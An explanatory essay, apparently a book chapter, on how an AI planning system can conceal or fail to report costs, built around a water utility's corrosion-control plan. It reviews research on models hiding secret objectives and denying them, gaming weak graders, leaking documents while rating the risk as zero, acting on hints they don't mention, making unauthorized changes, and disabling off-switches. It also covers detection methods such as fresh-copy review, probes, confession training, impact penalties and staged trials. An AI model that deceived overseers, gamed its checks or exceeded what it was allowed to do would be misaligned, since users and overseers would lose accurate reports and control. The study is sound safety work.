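A specific admission that matches the files, such as a figure for the sewage works drawn from the discharge data, shows that the system has the information now. But it may have looked this up only after being asked. That is much less likely if the session log shows that the system opened the discharge file before writing the proposal. A vague warning about environmental effects is weak evidence, since a system could attach one to any plan.

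A denial is also weak evidence, because models tend to judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as software fixes, either in a new session or in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own output. In a new session, the ratings scored 0.99 at separating working fixes from failing ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.89 when models wrote and rated a fix in the same response, and to 0.92 when they rated it in the next turn. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve code that followed unsafe instructions planted in the files when the code appeared as their own output.

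Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias, which came mainly from the layout of the conversation. More reasoning did not consistently reduce it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the document. The same leniency could produce a denial about the sewage works, even if the system had not learned to hide costs.

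### Asking a fresh copy

A new session of the same model, with the same files and no sign of who wrote the plan, avoids much of this bias. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The *blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

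Across 14 open models, recovery from errors was on average 64.5% lower when the errors were in the model's own output than when the same errors were in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 in its own. The models did not lack the knowledge, since they could correct the same errors when the user made them.

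Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake, and found that training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced it by 76%. So reasons unrelated to approval can keep a system from mentioning a flaw it is able to recognize.

Fresh copies did much worse on natural errors. When Tsui presented models' own real mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it. One fresh copy that finds nothing wrong with option B is therefore weak evidence that the information was unavailable to the system. Even if each copy independently has a one in five chance of noticing the sewage works, ten copies will all miss it about 11% of the time.

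If a copy finds the cost, the model could have worked it out from those files. But the copy was looking for flaws, while the original system was writing a plan, so the original may never have considered the cost. The utility can learn more by varying what the copies receive. Suppose eight of ten copies name the sewage works when they have the discharge data, and one of ten does without it. The data is then the likely source, and the utility should check whether the original session read it. If copies find the cost only by running a wastewater simulation that the original skipped, the case looks more like rewarded ignorance than a known cost left out.

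The utility should also give the copies some plans that engineers have already found free of such costs. A model asked for flaws will usually name some, so the utility can use these plans to measure how often the model names the sewage works without good reason.

### Flaws a model recognizes but does not volunteer

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues compared the flaws a model could recognize with those it could describe. They trained the same models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and write critiques. They then selected the better of two answers in two ways, by the model's yes-or-no judgment and by the severity of its critiques. If selecting by judgment gave better answers than selecting by critique, the model was responding to something it had not put into words.

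The judgments did better than the critiques on text summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading questions. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger, so greater ability alone did not lead models to describe more of what they recognized. Even so, people who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

A gap of this kind can appear even when the model hasn't identified a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might mark a summary down because it recognizes the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor. The utility's system might similarly give low marks to every plan with an additive, without representing any cost at the sewage works.

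A utility can run a simpler version of the comparison. It gives some fresh copies a list of possible costs, including the sewage works and several that engineers have ruled out, and asks how likely each one is. It asks other copies only to name any flaws. If copies reliably pick the sewage works from the list but never raise it themselves, specific questions will get more out of the system than general ones. The false entries matter because a list can suggest a cost the model had not thought of. Running the same test on the version from before approval training would show whether training has widened the gap.

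### Rewarding honest admissions

Developers can also train a system to admit things. OpenAI has tried *confessions*, in which a system writes a second output after its main one and earns a separate reward for honesty alone. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI post that compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained from the offense.

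One of OpenAI's experiments closely resembles learned concealment. A system learned to trick a weak automatic grader into accepting text with the wrong number of words per line. As training continued, the grader caught fewer of the wrong answers, but the system confessed to more of them, eventually reaching 100%. The researchers did not repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed. GPT-5-Thinking, the model in OpenAI's wider tests, already confessed fairly well before confession training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its earlier confessions. Some of its later improvement may reflect thoroughness more than honesty.

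In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a hidden objective, such as booking only one airline's overpriced flights, and told it to keep the objective secret. When they questioned it afterward, it always denied having a hidden objective. Next, they trained it on 770 short examples in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct.

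After this training, direct questions detected the hidden objectives almost perfectly. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. The model falsely admitted to an objective in at most 1% of control cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Questions about harm worked less well, partly because an overpriced flight is undesirable but not obviously harmful. The utility should therefore ask whether the system left out a cost it had information about, rather than whether the plan is harmful.

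In these tests, the model could read its hidden objective in its instructions. Approval training can produce a habit that no text describes, and these results don't show that a system could report such a habit. The results are more relevant to discharge data that the system has read. The utility can test whether its own system admits leaving out costs it has read by putting a known cost into the files of 50 test requests. The system's denial about option B has some weight if it admits 45 of the omissions it makes, but very little if it admits five.

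### Knowledge that affects a choice but not the explanation

A system can act on information without mentioning it when it explains what it did. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Exame also reports later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it there. An investigator should therefore look for steps that make sense only if the system had the information, such as setting a dose just below the level at which the sewage works would start testing for the additive.

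The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

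The experiment with hints suggests a test that doesn't depend on what the system reports. The utility repeats the original request many times, half with the real discharge data and half with a version in which the additive is harmless. If the plans or descriptions differ between the two halves, the data affects the output, even if the system reports otherwise. If they don't differ, the system is probably not using the data, and explaining its significance may help more than demanding candor. But a system that has learned to always leave out wastewater could also give the same description in both halves, so the utility should compare which plans it chooses as well as how it describes them.

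### Examining internal representations

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a particular kind of information from a model's internal activity. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to measure how much models know but don't express. They asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The scores came from either a probe or the model's own probabilities.

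The probes found 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So the model may still represent a cost internally even if that cost never comes up in its answers, however many copies the utility asks.

Another experiment is closer to concealment. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts how Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes in the middle layers often recovered the right answer regardless of what the model wrote.

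To apply this to option B, the developer would need many plans for which engineers have already established the wastewater costs. It would train a probe to predict those costs from the system's internal activity, test it on other plans, and then run it on a replay of the session that produced option B. Unlike a fresh copy's criticism, a positive reading is evidence about the system's state as it wrote the proposal. But the probe may be detecting something that accompanies the cost, such as the word "additive." The developer can check by training a second classifier on the text of the input files alone. If that classifier predicts the costs equally well, the probe adds little evidence that the system knew of the cost.

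Even a sound probe shows only that the information was present, not that it influenced the proposal. To test for influence, the developer has to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. Tsui did this with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He measured how their internal activity differed when an error was their own rather than in the user's message. When he shifted the activity along that difference, the models corrected more of their own errors.

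The theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't cover methods that look inside a model, but a probe can fail much as a reporter can. Its training examples come from costs that engineers could establish, so it may learn to predict what an engineer would conclude instead of what the system has represented. A negative reading is also uncertain, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The negative reading is more convincing if the same probe detects comparable costs in plans where the system is known to have used the data. A utility that reaches the system only through the developer's servers would have to ask the developer to run these tests.

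## Remedies for costs nobody modeled

Even an honest AI can't reveal a cost that nobody knows about, so the utility has to either learn something new before it approves a plan or limit the damage from a surprise. Searching for harms comes first, because a plan is easiest to drop before anyone has started on it.

### Searching for harms before approval

A plan can do exactly what the utility asked and still cause harm that nobody thought to check for. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. A user wanted a script that appends one file to another without appending the same text again on a second run. An AI agent prevented the repetition by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. Four leading agents did the requested work in 95% of 150 such tasks, but did it without causing the harm in only 37%. The benchmark includes only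 tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused harm, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found lower rates in office work, though its tasks also had built-in traps. Eleven models handled 201 requests about email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user hadn't authorized. Without the deliberately ambiguous requests, the figure was 4.1%. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the item belonged to a series or had linked records in another tool. The utility might therefore start its search wherever a plan affects something connected to another system, such as the pipes, which connect to the sewers.

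Each task in this benchmark comes with a list of permitted changes, and a program flags every other change, so the benchmark doesn't need a list of possible harms. The utility could likewise list what a corrosion plan may alter and investigate anything else it alters. It would then flag the chemical entering the wastewater for investigation before anyone knew whether this was expensive.

Some harms become apparent only when someone combines two facts that look harmless separately. *SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday hazards of this kind, such as allergies and medication interactions. At the utility, a chemist may know the dose, while a manager at the sewage works knows which chemicals kill the bacteria in the treatment tanks. If they report separately, neither has a reason to object. They are more likely to notice the harm if they go through the plan together.

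Leaving out a whole group of experts is riskier than having too few of one kind. Utah learned this from a pilot, begun in January 2026, that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts that in April the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted the board. Utah kept the program but dropped two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Call for Reviewers* has since invited practitioners from every health profession to review proposals.

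Two teams that search separately can also estimate how many costs they both missed. Suppose the first team finds eight costs, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's costs. If it also found half of all the costs, there are 12. Together the teams have found 10, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some costs are easy for both teams to find and others are hard for both, and it can't include a cost that neither team had any chance of finding.

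AI critics can do part of the search. To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues had one model study how an agent did an ordinary task. The model then reworded the request slightly and wrote a test for a harm the agent might now cause. If the attempt failed, the model saw what had happened and tried again. With GPT-5.5 in this role, 21% of searches found a harm on the first attempt and 71% within five. Many of these harms also occurred with agents stronger than any model involved in the search, so a critic may not need to be as capable as the system it examines. But these critics could change the request until something went wrong and test each idea on an isolated computer. The utility's critics would have to find the flaw in a fixed plan, without a sewage works on which to test their ideas.

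A critic that earns something for every objection will raise a great many. In a sample of Chen and colleagues' test cases, human reviewers judged 84% of those with the highest automatic quality scores valid, but only 8% of those with the lowest. It makes more sense to pay *r* for each cost that a test confirms and deduct *f* for each that turns out to be unfounded. A critic who thinks an objection has probability *p* of being right gains by raising it when

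*p* > *f* / (*r* + *f*).

With a payment of 9 and a deduction of 1, the critic reports anything it considers more than 10% likely. An AI critic receives these amounts as reward during training. The reward should depend on the test result, because a critic rewarded for convincing the reviewer may learn to make unfounded objections sound convincing.

The same search can uncover concealed costs if the critics work from the plan and the original files instead of the system's description. But a critic built from the same model as the system may share its habits. If the critics' findings affect the system's ratings, training will favor plans whose costs these critics miss, so the utility should bring in new critics from time to time.

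### The rule of three

When the search is over, the utility can try the plan on a small scale. Suppose each case has the same probability *p* of harm and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the harm rate at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is known as the *rule of three*.

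| Cases without harm | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

If the true rate were 3%, 100 clean cases in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to show that. If one of the 100 goes wrong, the 95% upper bound on the rate rises from 3% to about 4.7%.

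The right *n* is hard to choose because it depends on which cost is being tested. A trial of the additive in a district with 10,000 homes gives 10,000 cases for problems with household boilers, perhaps fewer if the homes share water chemistry. But all the wastewater goes to one sewage works, so the trial gives only one case for harm to sewage works. Even if the trial found no harm there, the upper bound on the share of sewage works the additive would harm would still be 95%.

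### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began a trial with stages of this kind on October 5, 2026. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and can issue a first prescription for one of eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay describes three stages. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

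If no patient came to harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the harm rate at about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the second stage as about 500 patients instead of 400, which would lower the second bound to 0.5%. For comparison, Doctronic's plan had physicians review 250 requests beforehand and the next 1,000 afterward, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. If none of those requests led to harm, the bound would be 1.2% after the first 250 and 0.24% after all 1,250.

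The first 100 patients are weaker evidence about the app than the bound suggests, because a clean record also reflects the work of physicians, who can correct a bad prescription before it reaches a patient. Of the first 500 patients, only 400 have used prescriptions that the app issued alone, and the bound for those 400 is 0.75%.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that, to reach the next stage, the app must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss a single "hard stop," a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug. The strength of the second condition depends on how many such patients turn up. If there were 10 among the first 100, catching all of them would still be consistent with missing up to 26% of such patients in the long run.

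The bounds also cover only harms that have had time to appear. The pilot moves on after a certain number of patients, and the 500th may enroll long before the first has used a cream for a year. Suppose a harm takes six months to develop and only 40 patients have been in the pilot that long. Then *n* is 40 for that harm, and the bound is about 7%.

The bound also assumes that every harm is detected. If the checks detect only a fraction *d* of harms, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*), so 500 patients and a detection rate of one half give 1.2% instead of 0.6%. According to KSL, patients have weekly check-ins, which should reveal the expected redness and peeling. A skin disease that the app has misidentified as acne might take longer to discover. Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Such tests can show whether the app chooses sensibly, but not how the patients' skin would have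 reacted.

### Stopping a trial and undoing it

A small trial limits damage only if the utility can stop it and reverse its effects. Companies applying to the Utah program must plan for returning to an earlier stage if results get worse, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. The utility could similarly decide in advance when to stop using the additive, for example if its concentration at the sewage works passes a certain level.

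*POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky actions by AI agents, gives actions credit according to how reversible they are. An action with an exact inverse gets full credit. If a later action can only compensate for it, the credit falls by the loss that remains. An action that is reversible only within a limit, such as a deadline, gets no credit once the limit has passed. Actions that use something up for good or have effects outside the system get none. The utility can turn off the dosing pump within minutes, but it can't recover an additive that has already reached a river, so it should first try the additive where the wastewater goes into a holding tank.

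Trials give much less protection against learned concealment if the system has trained on their results. Suppose each trial lasts three months and determines the plan's rating. An additive that costs the sewage works 6 from the first week gets a rating of 4. One that builds up in the tanks and costs 6 from the fifth month gets a rating of 10. Training on these ratings favors the slow additive, even if nothing in the system represents the delay. A trial that finds no harm then gives no useful limit on later harm, because the trial period is no longer representative of what follows. The utility can keep observing some sites after the trial officially ends, vary the length of trials, and measure the chemical as it accumulates instead of waiting for the cost to appear.

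### Monitoring outcomes after adoption

Some costs are too rare for any trial to detect reliably. The utility would need to observe about 30,000 households to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one household in 10,000. Only full adoption will provide that many, so somebody has to keep checking for harms after the decision.

How soon the utility finds a problem depends heavily on what it measures. The additive raises the sewage works' spending by 6 million a year, or 0.5 million a month. Suppose monthly spending normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 million, independently from month to month, and the utility raises an alarm when the average since adoption is two standard errors above normal. A check after 16 months would have only an even chance of raising the alarm. A chemist who tests the incoming wastewater for the additive could find it in a day,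 because there was none before.

Adopting the plan in some districts later than others also helps. If costs rise even in the districts that haven't adopted it yet, the cause is probably something else, such as the price of electricity. This works only for costs that the utility can measure separately in each district.

Utah requires both regular and urgent reports. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours and disclose how often its app agrees with the physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The state's general rules, in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, also require a report on safety and benefits by the end of the eleventh month. Harms that take longer to appear won't be in that report, so urgent reporting has to continue afterward.

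The earlier refill pilot shows that a clean early record can be weak evidence of safety. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a physician or other licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that results from the first five months suggested the system generally agreed with physicians, though the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review, which should be more informative than further reports from the company.

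If the monitoring results never reach training, the system can't adapt to them, so they can reveal concealed costs as well as unmodeled ones. Feeding the results back into training improves the ratings, but it also rewards plans whose costs fall outside the measurements. The utility can therefore keep a few measurements out of training and have someone other than the system that writes the proposals choose which ones.

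### Penalizing side effects in general

Nobody can list every harm in advance, so some researchers have tried to penalize large effects of any kind. An *impact measure* compares the world after an action with a baseline, usually the world after doing nothing, and penalizes the difference. Two well-known versions measure how much an action changes what someone could still do later.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the future states that an action puts out of reach. Let Reach(*x*, *y*) be 1 if it is possible to get from state *x* to state *y* and 0 if it isn't. More refined versions use values in between for states that take longer to reach. If an action leads to *x* and doing nothing leads to *x*₀, the *relative reachability* penalty is the average over all states *y* of

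max(Reach(*x*₀, *y*) − Reach(*x*, *y*), 0).

Suppose the water system has five future states, all reachable if the utility does nothing. Relining the pipes puts one out of reach, because nobody can remove the lining, so its penalty is 1/5. The additive permanently contaminates the treatment tanks and puts three out of reach, so its penalty is 3/5. The reviewer gave relining a 6 and the additive a 7. If the penalty has weight λ, relining scores 6 − 0.2λ and the additive scores 7 − 0.6λ. Relining scores higher once λ exceeds 2.5. Above 30, both scores are negative and the utility does nothing, which scores 0.

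*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) bases its penalty on goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) estimate how well an agent could achieve each of a set of auxiliary goals after acting and after doing nothing. They sum the absolute differences between these estimates, divide by a scale, such as the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, and multiply by λ.

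| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After relining | After the additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use sewage sludge on farmland | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Sell treated wastewater to a factory | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Replace the pipes later | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of differences | 0 | 2 | 9 |

With a scale of 30 and λ at 15, relining scores 6 − 15 · 2/30 = 5, and the additive scores 7 − 15 · 9/30 = 2.5. The penalty rises because contamination interferes with other things people might want, so the utility never has to state that contaminated wastewater is bad.

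Turner and colleagues penalize increases as well as decreases in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that. In their *gridworlds*, small simulations in which an agent moves around a grid, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects.

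The choice of baseline can create new problems, as Krakovna and colleagues found in similar simulations. When the baseline was the world's starting state, an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, since eating it would change the world. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

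But that comparison can miss delayed effects. In an example by Turner and colleagues, the agent has two steps in which to disable an off-switch. Disabling it at the first step looks only slightly different from waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the second. With the discounting they used in their experiments, the penalty is 1 instead of about 250. Simulating far enough into the future corrects this, provided the simulation includes the effect.

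This requirement limits how much impact measures can help with unmodeled costs. They can penalize an effect that nobody has listed as a harm, but only if the effect is predicted. If the utility's simulation doesn't include the sewage works, the additive gets a penalty of zero. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents perfect predictions of what would happen if they did nothing. One version of Turner and colleagues' agent learned without a model, but it practiced for 6,000 episodes, which a utility can't do with a city's water supply.

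### Impact penalties in language-model agents

Exact calculations of reachability are impractical outside small simulations. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with scores from a panel of smaller language models. Each panel member scores an action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. After each decision, the method updates the weight of the penalty:

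new λ = old λ + η(loss − α).

The loss is 1 if something bad happened and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A bad outcome makes the system more cautious, and good outcomes slowly make it less cautious.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a text adventure with ethical choices and on 300 software repairs. In the repair test, the most thorough repair contained a deliberate security flaw about half the time, and the cautious alternative was a minimal repair.

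| Tolerated rate (α) | Ethical violations in the game | Game reward | Flawed repairs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious choice | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 55.0% | 29.0% |

In the game, the penalty roughly halved violations and barely lowered the reward. In the repair test, limiting flawed repairs to 5% eliminated almost all of the advantage over always choosing the minimal repair. How much caution reduces performance evidently depends on whether the most useful options are also the most dangerous.

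In both tests, the method received prompt feedback on whether its last choice had been bad. The utility would have to wait until the costs appeared. Overman and Bayati prove an upper bound on the rate of bad outcomes, and a delay of *D* decisions adds *D* divided by the number of decisions so far to that bound. If the utility decides once a month and learns of costs a year later, *D* is 12. After 60 decisions, the delay alone adds 20 percentage points to the bound. A cost that nobody ever traces back to the plan doesn't count as a loss. Overman and Bayati also warn that their method suits long-run rates better than extremely rare catastrophes.

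The repair test used an agent that was told to plant flaws but had not learned through training what the panel overlooks. A system that had learned this might favor actions that the panel scores about the same as the cautious alternative. Such actions receive almost no penalty, however much damage they do.

### Settling for a good plan

The utility can also search less hard, since a harder search can favor options with larger unseen costs. *Satisficing* means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. *Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means choosing at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can help prevent side effects but doesn't measure them.

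Quantilization limits expected harm even if nobody knows what the harm is. Suppose the utility draws at random from the top tenth of 1,000 recipes. Each recipe in that group has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the utility drew from all of them. No recipe becomes more than ten times as likely, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of a recipe drawn from all 1,000. In general, drawing from the top fraction *q* multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/*q*. Choosing the top recipe out of 1,000 can multiply it by 1,000.

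The table again uses the additive recipes for which half of each unit of visible benefit is real. The last column adds the overload at the sewage works, an extra loss of 2 when the visible benefit is above 2.

| How the utility chooses among 1,000 recipes | Visible benefit | True value without overload | True value with overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| At random from the top half | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
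| First with a visible benefit of at least 1 | 1.53 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| At random from the top tenth | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| At random from the top hundredth | 2.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| The best-looking | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.38 |

If there is no overload, drawing from the top tenth yields 0.74 less than using the best-looking recipe, a loss of nearly half. If there is an overload, it turns an expected loss into a gain. But drawing from the top hundredth gives the worst result of all, because every recipe in that group overloads the works. The right fraction depends on where overloads begin, which the utility doesn't know. If unseen costs grew faster than visible benefits throughout the range, even drawing from the top half would be worse than picking a recipe at random.

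The protection also weakens when a plan consists of many choices. If the utility draws from the top tenth at each of three successive steps, the limit on expected harm rises from 10 times to 1,000 times (10 · 10 · 10). Drawing once from the top tenth of a set of complete plans keeps the limit at 10 times.

These limits compare the result with a random draw from the available options, so they are only as good as those options. If approval training has led the system to omit costs from 66% of its drafts, a random draw from those drafts will probably omit a cost too. Satisficing has another weakness if the system decides which plan the reviewer sees first, because the system then chooses the first acceptable plan. The utility needs options from another source, such as plans engineers have used elsewhere or drafts from a version of the system before approval training.

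## Changing training so that hiding costs stops paying

Taking plans from another source avoids the system's habit of omitting costs but doesn't change the ratings that produced it. Changing the training can reduce the 3 points the system gains by leaving the sewage works out of option B's description, or the 1 point it gains by proposing B instead of A. A change that removes one of these gains often leaves the other.

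### Rating a plan after its consequences appear

If reviewers wait for the bill from the sewage works before they rate the plan, B gets a 4 whether or not its description mentioned the bill, and A wins with a 6.

Waiting to see how plans turn out is slow, and the bad ones affect people in the meantime. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed *hindsight simulation*, which uses a language model as a *world model* to simulate what happens after a user acts on an AI system's advice. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the simulated outcome. In ordinary RLHF, evaluators have to predict the outcome themselves, and the system can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. The world model determines facts such as whether a television has the promised resolution without using the system's advice. It may be wrong, but the system can't make it more wrong by describing the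 television differently.

The researchers trained small Llama models as advisers in a simulated shop. When the models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the customers' true benefit fell below zero. Both rose when the ratings were given with hindsight. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two assistants. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a feature the person needed, and otherwise up to 1 depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0.

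| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The ratings people gave before they knew the outcome would not have told the two assistants apart.

Buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement, and people who didn't buy learned nothing new. This kind of feedback can't correct a system that talks customers out of a good purchase. The utility has the same problem with plans it rejects, because it never finds out how they would have turned out.

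Some costs will also appear too late to affect the rating. Suppose B's cost surfaces before the rating with probability *q*, and reviewers otherwise use their usual allowance of 3. If the description omits the cost, B's average rating is 7 − 3*q*. This falls below A's 6 once *q* exceeds one third, so hindsight can make training favor the better plan even if most costs surface after the rating. But an honest description of B still gets only 4, so when B is the only plan available, omitting the cost earns a higher average rating unless *q* is 1.

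When raters judge a proposal after seeing its outcome, a cost lowers the rating whether or not anyone knew about it when the proposal was made. Hindsight ratings therefore also train a system away from unmodeled costs, provided those costs appear before the rating. Simulated outcomes do this only if the simulator models those costs.

### Correcting for what reviewers believe

A utility that can't wait may still learn more from the ratings it has. Lang and colleagues propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the reviewer believed had happened, rather than what did happen. Training then looks for true values that would lead a reviewer with those beliefs to give those ratings.

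In the corrosion example, the reviewer gives 7 to any plan with no listed cost, because they think the plan is equally likely to be harmless or to cost the sewage works 6. If *x* is the value of a harmless plan and *y* the value of a polluting one, then (*x* + *y*)/2 = 7. If the reviewer has also given 4 to an honest description of a polluting plan, then *y* is 4 and *x* is 10. Training can then reward the harmless option C with 10 and the polluting option B with 4, even though the reviewer gave 7 to both.

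The training software can make this correction only if it has information about which of the two plans pollutes. If nobody knows that the additive reaches the sewage works, the software won't have that information, so this remedy does nothing for an unmodeled cost.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on their two software installation examples, with two settings for each. They used a simulated overseer whose beliefs they specified exactly. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four cases, while the corrected training found it in three. In both NumPy cases, the corrected agent installed NumPy with the default log. When CUDA had little chance of installing and the overseer was very suspicious, the agent correctly stopped after the driver. But when CUDA had an even chance of installing and the overseer's suspicion was 50%, the agent still discarded error messages.

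Their *ambiguity* result explains the failure. Suppose the reviewer in the corrosion example had never rated an honest description of a polluting plan. The ratings would then show only that *x* and *y* add up to 14. The values could be 10 and 4, 7 and 7, or 2 and 12, and no number of further ratings of the same kind would determine which pair is correct.

In general, let *M* be the matrix of the overseer's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events. If *G* lists the true returns, the overseer's judgments are *M* · *G*. If a change *G*′ satisfies *M* · *G*′ = 0, the returns *G* + *G*′ lead to the same judgments as *G*, so training can't distinguish them. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the true returns only up to this ambiguity and a constant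 added to every return. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

In the failed case, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the suffix that discards errors. The overseer's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values it assigns to success with and without the suffix. If the overseer thinks the two are equally likely, the correct values of 11 and 11 fit its choices, but so do 17 with the suffix and 5 without it. If training settles on the second pair, it will favor the suffix. The other CUDA case was also partly ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

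Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as no ambiguity remains. Otherwise, the correction can lead to worse behavior than ordinary training would. Lang and colleagues construct a case where this happens even though the inferred values fit every choice.

The main practical difficulty is knowing the overseer's beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that an exact model of them isn't always necessary, and that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical. Judging from the corrosion example, an easier step may be to have reviewers rate some honest descriptions of every kind of cost they might otherwise have to guess at.

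### Letting a separate system write the description

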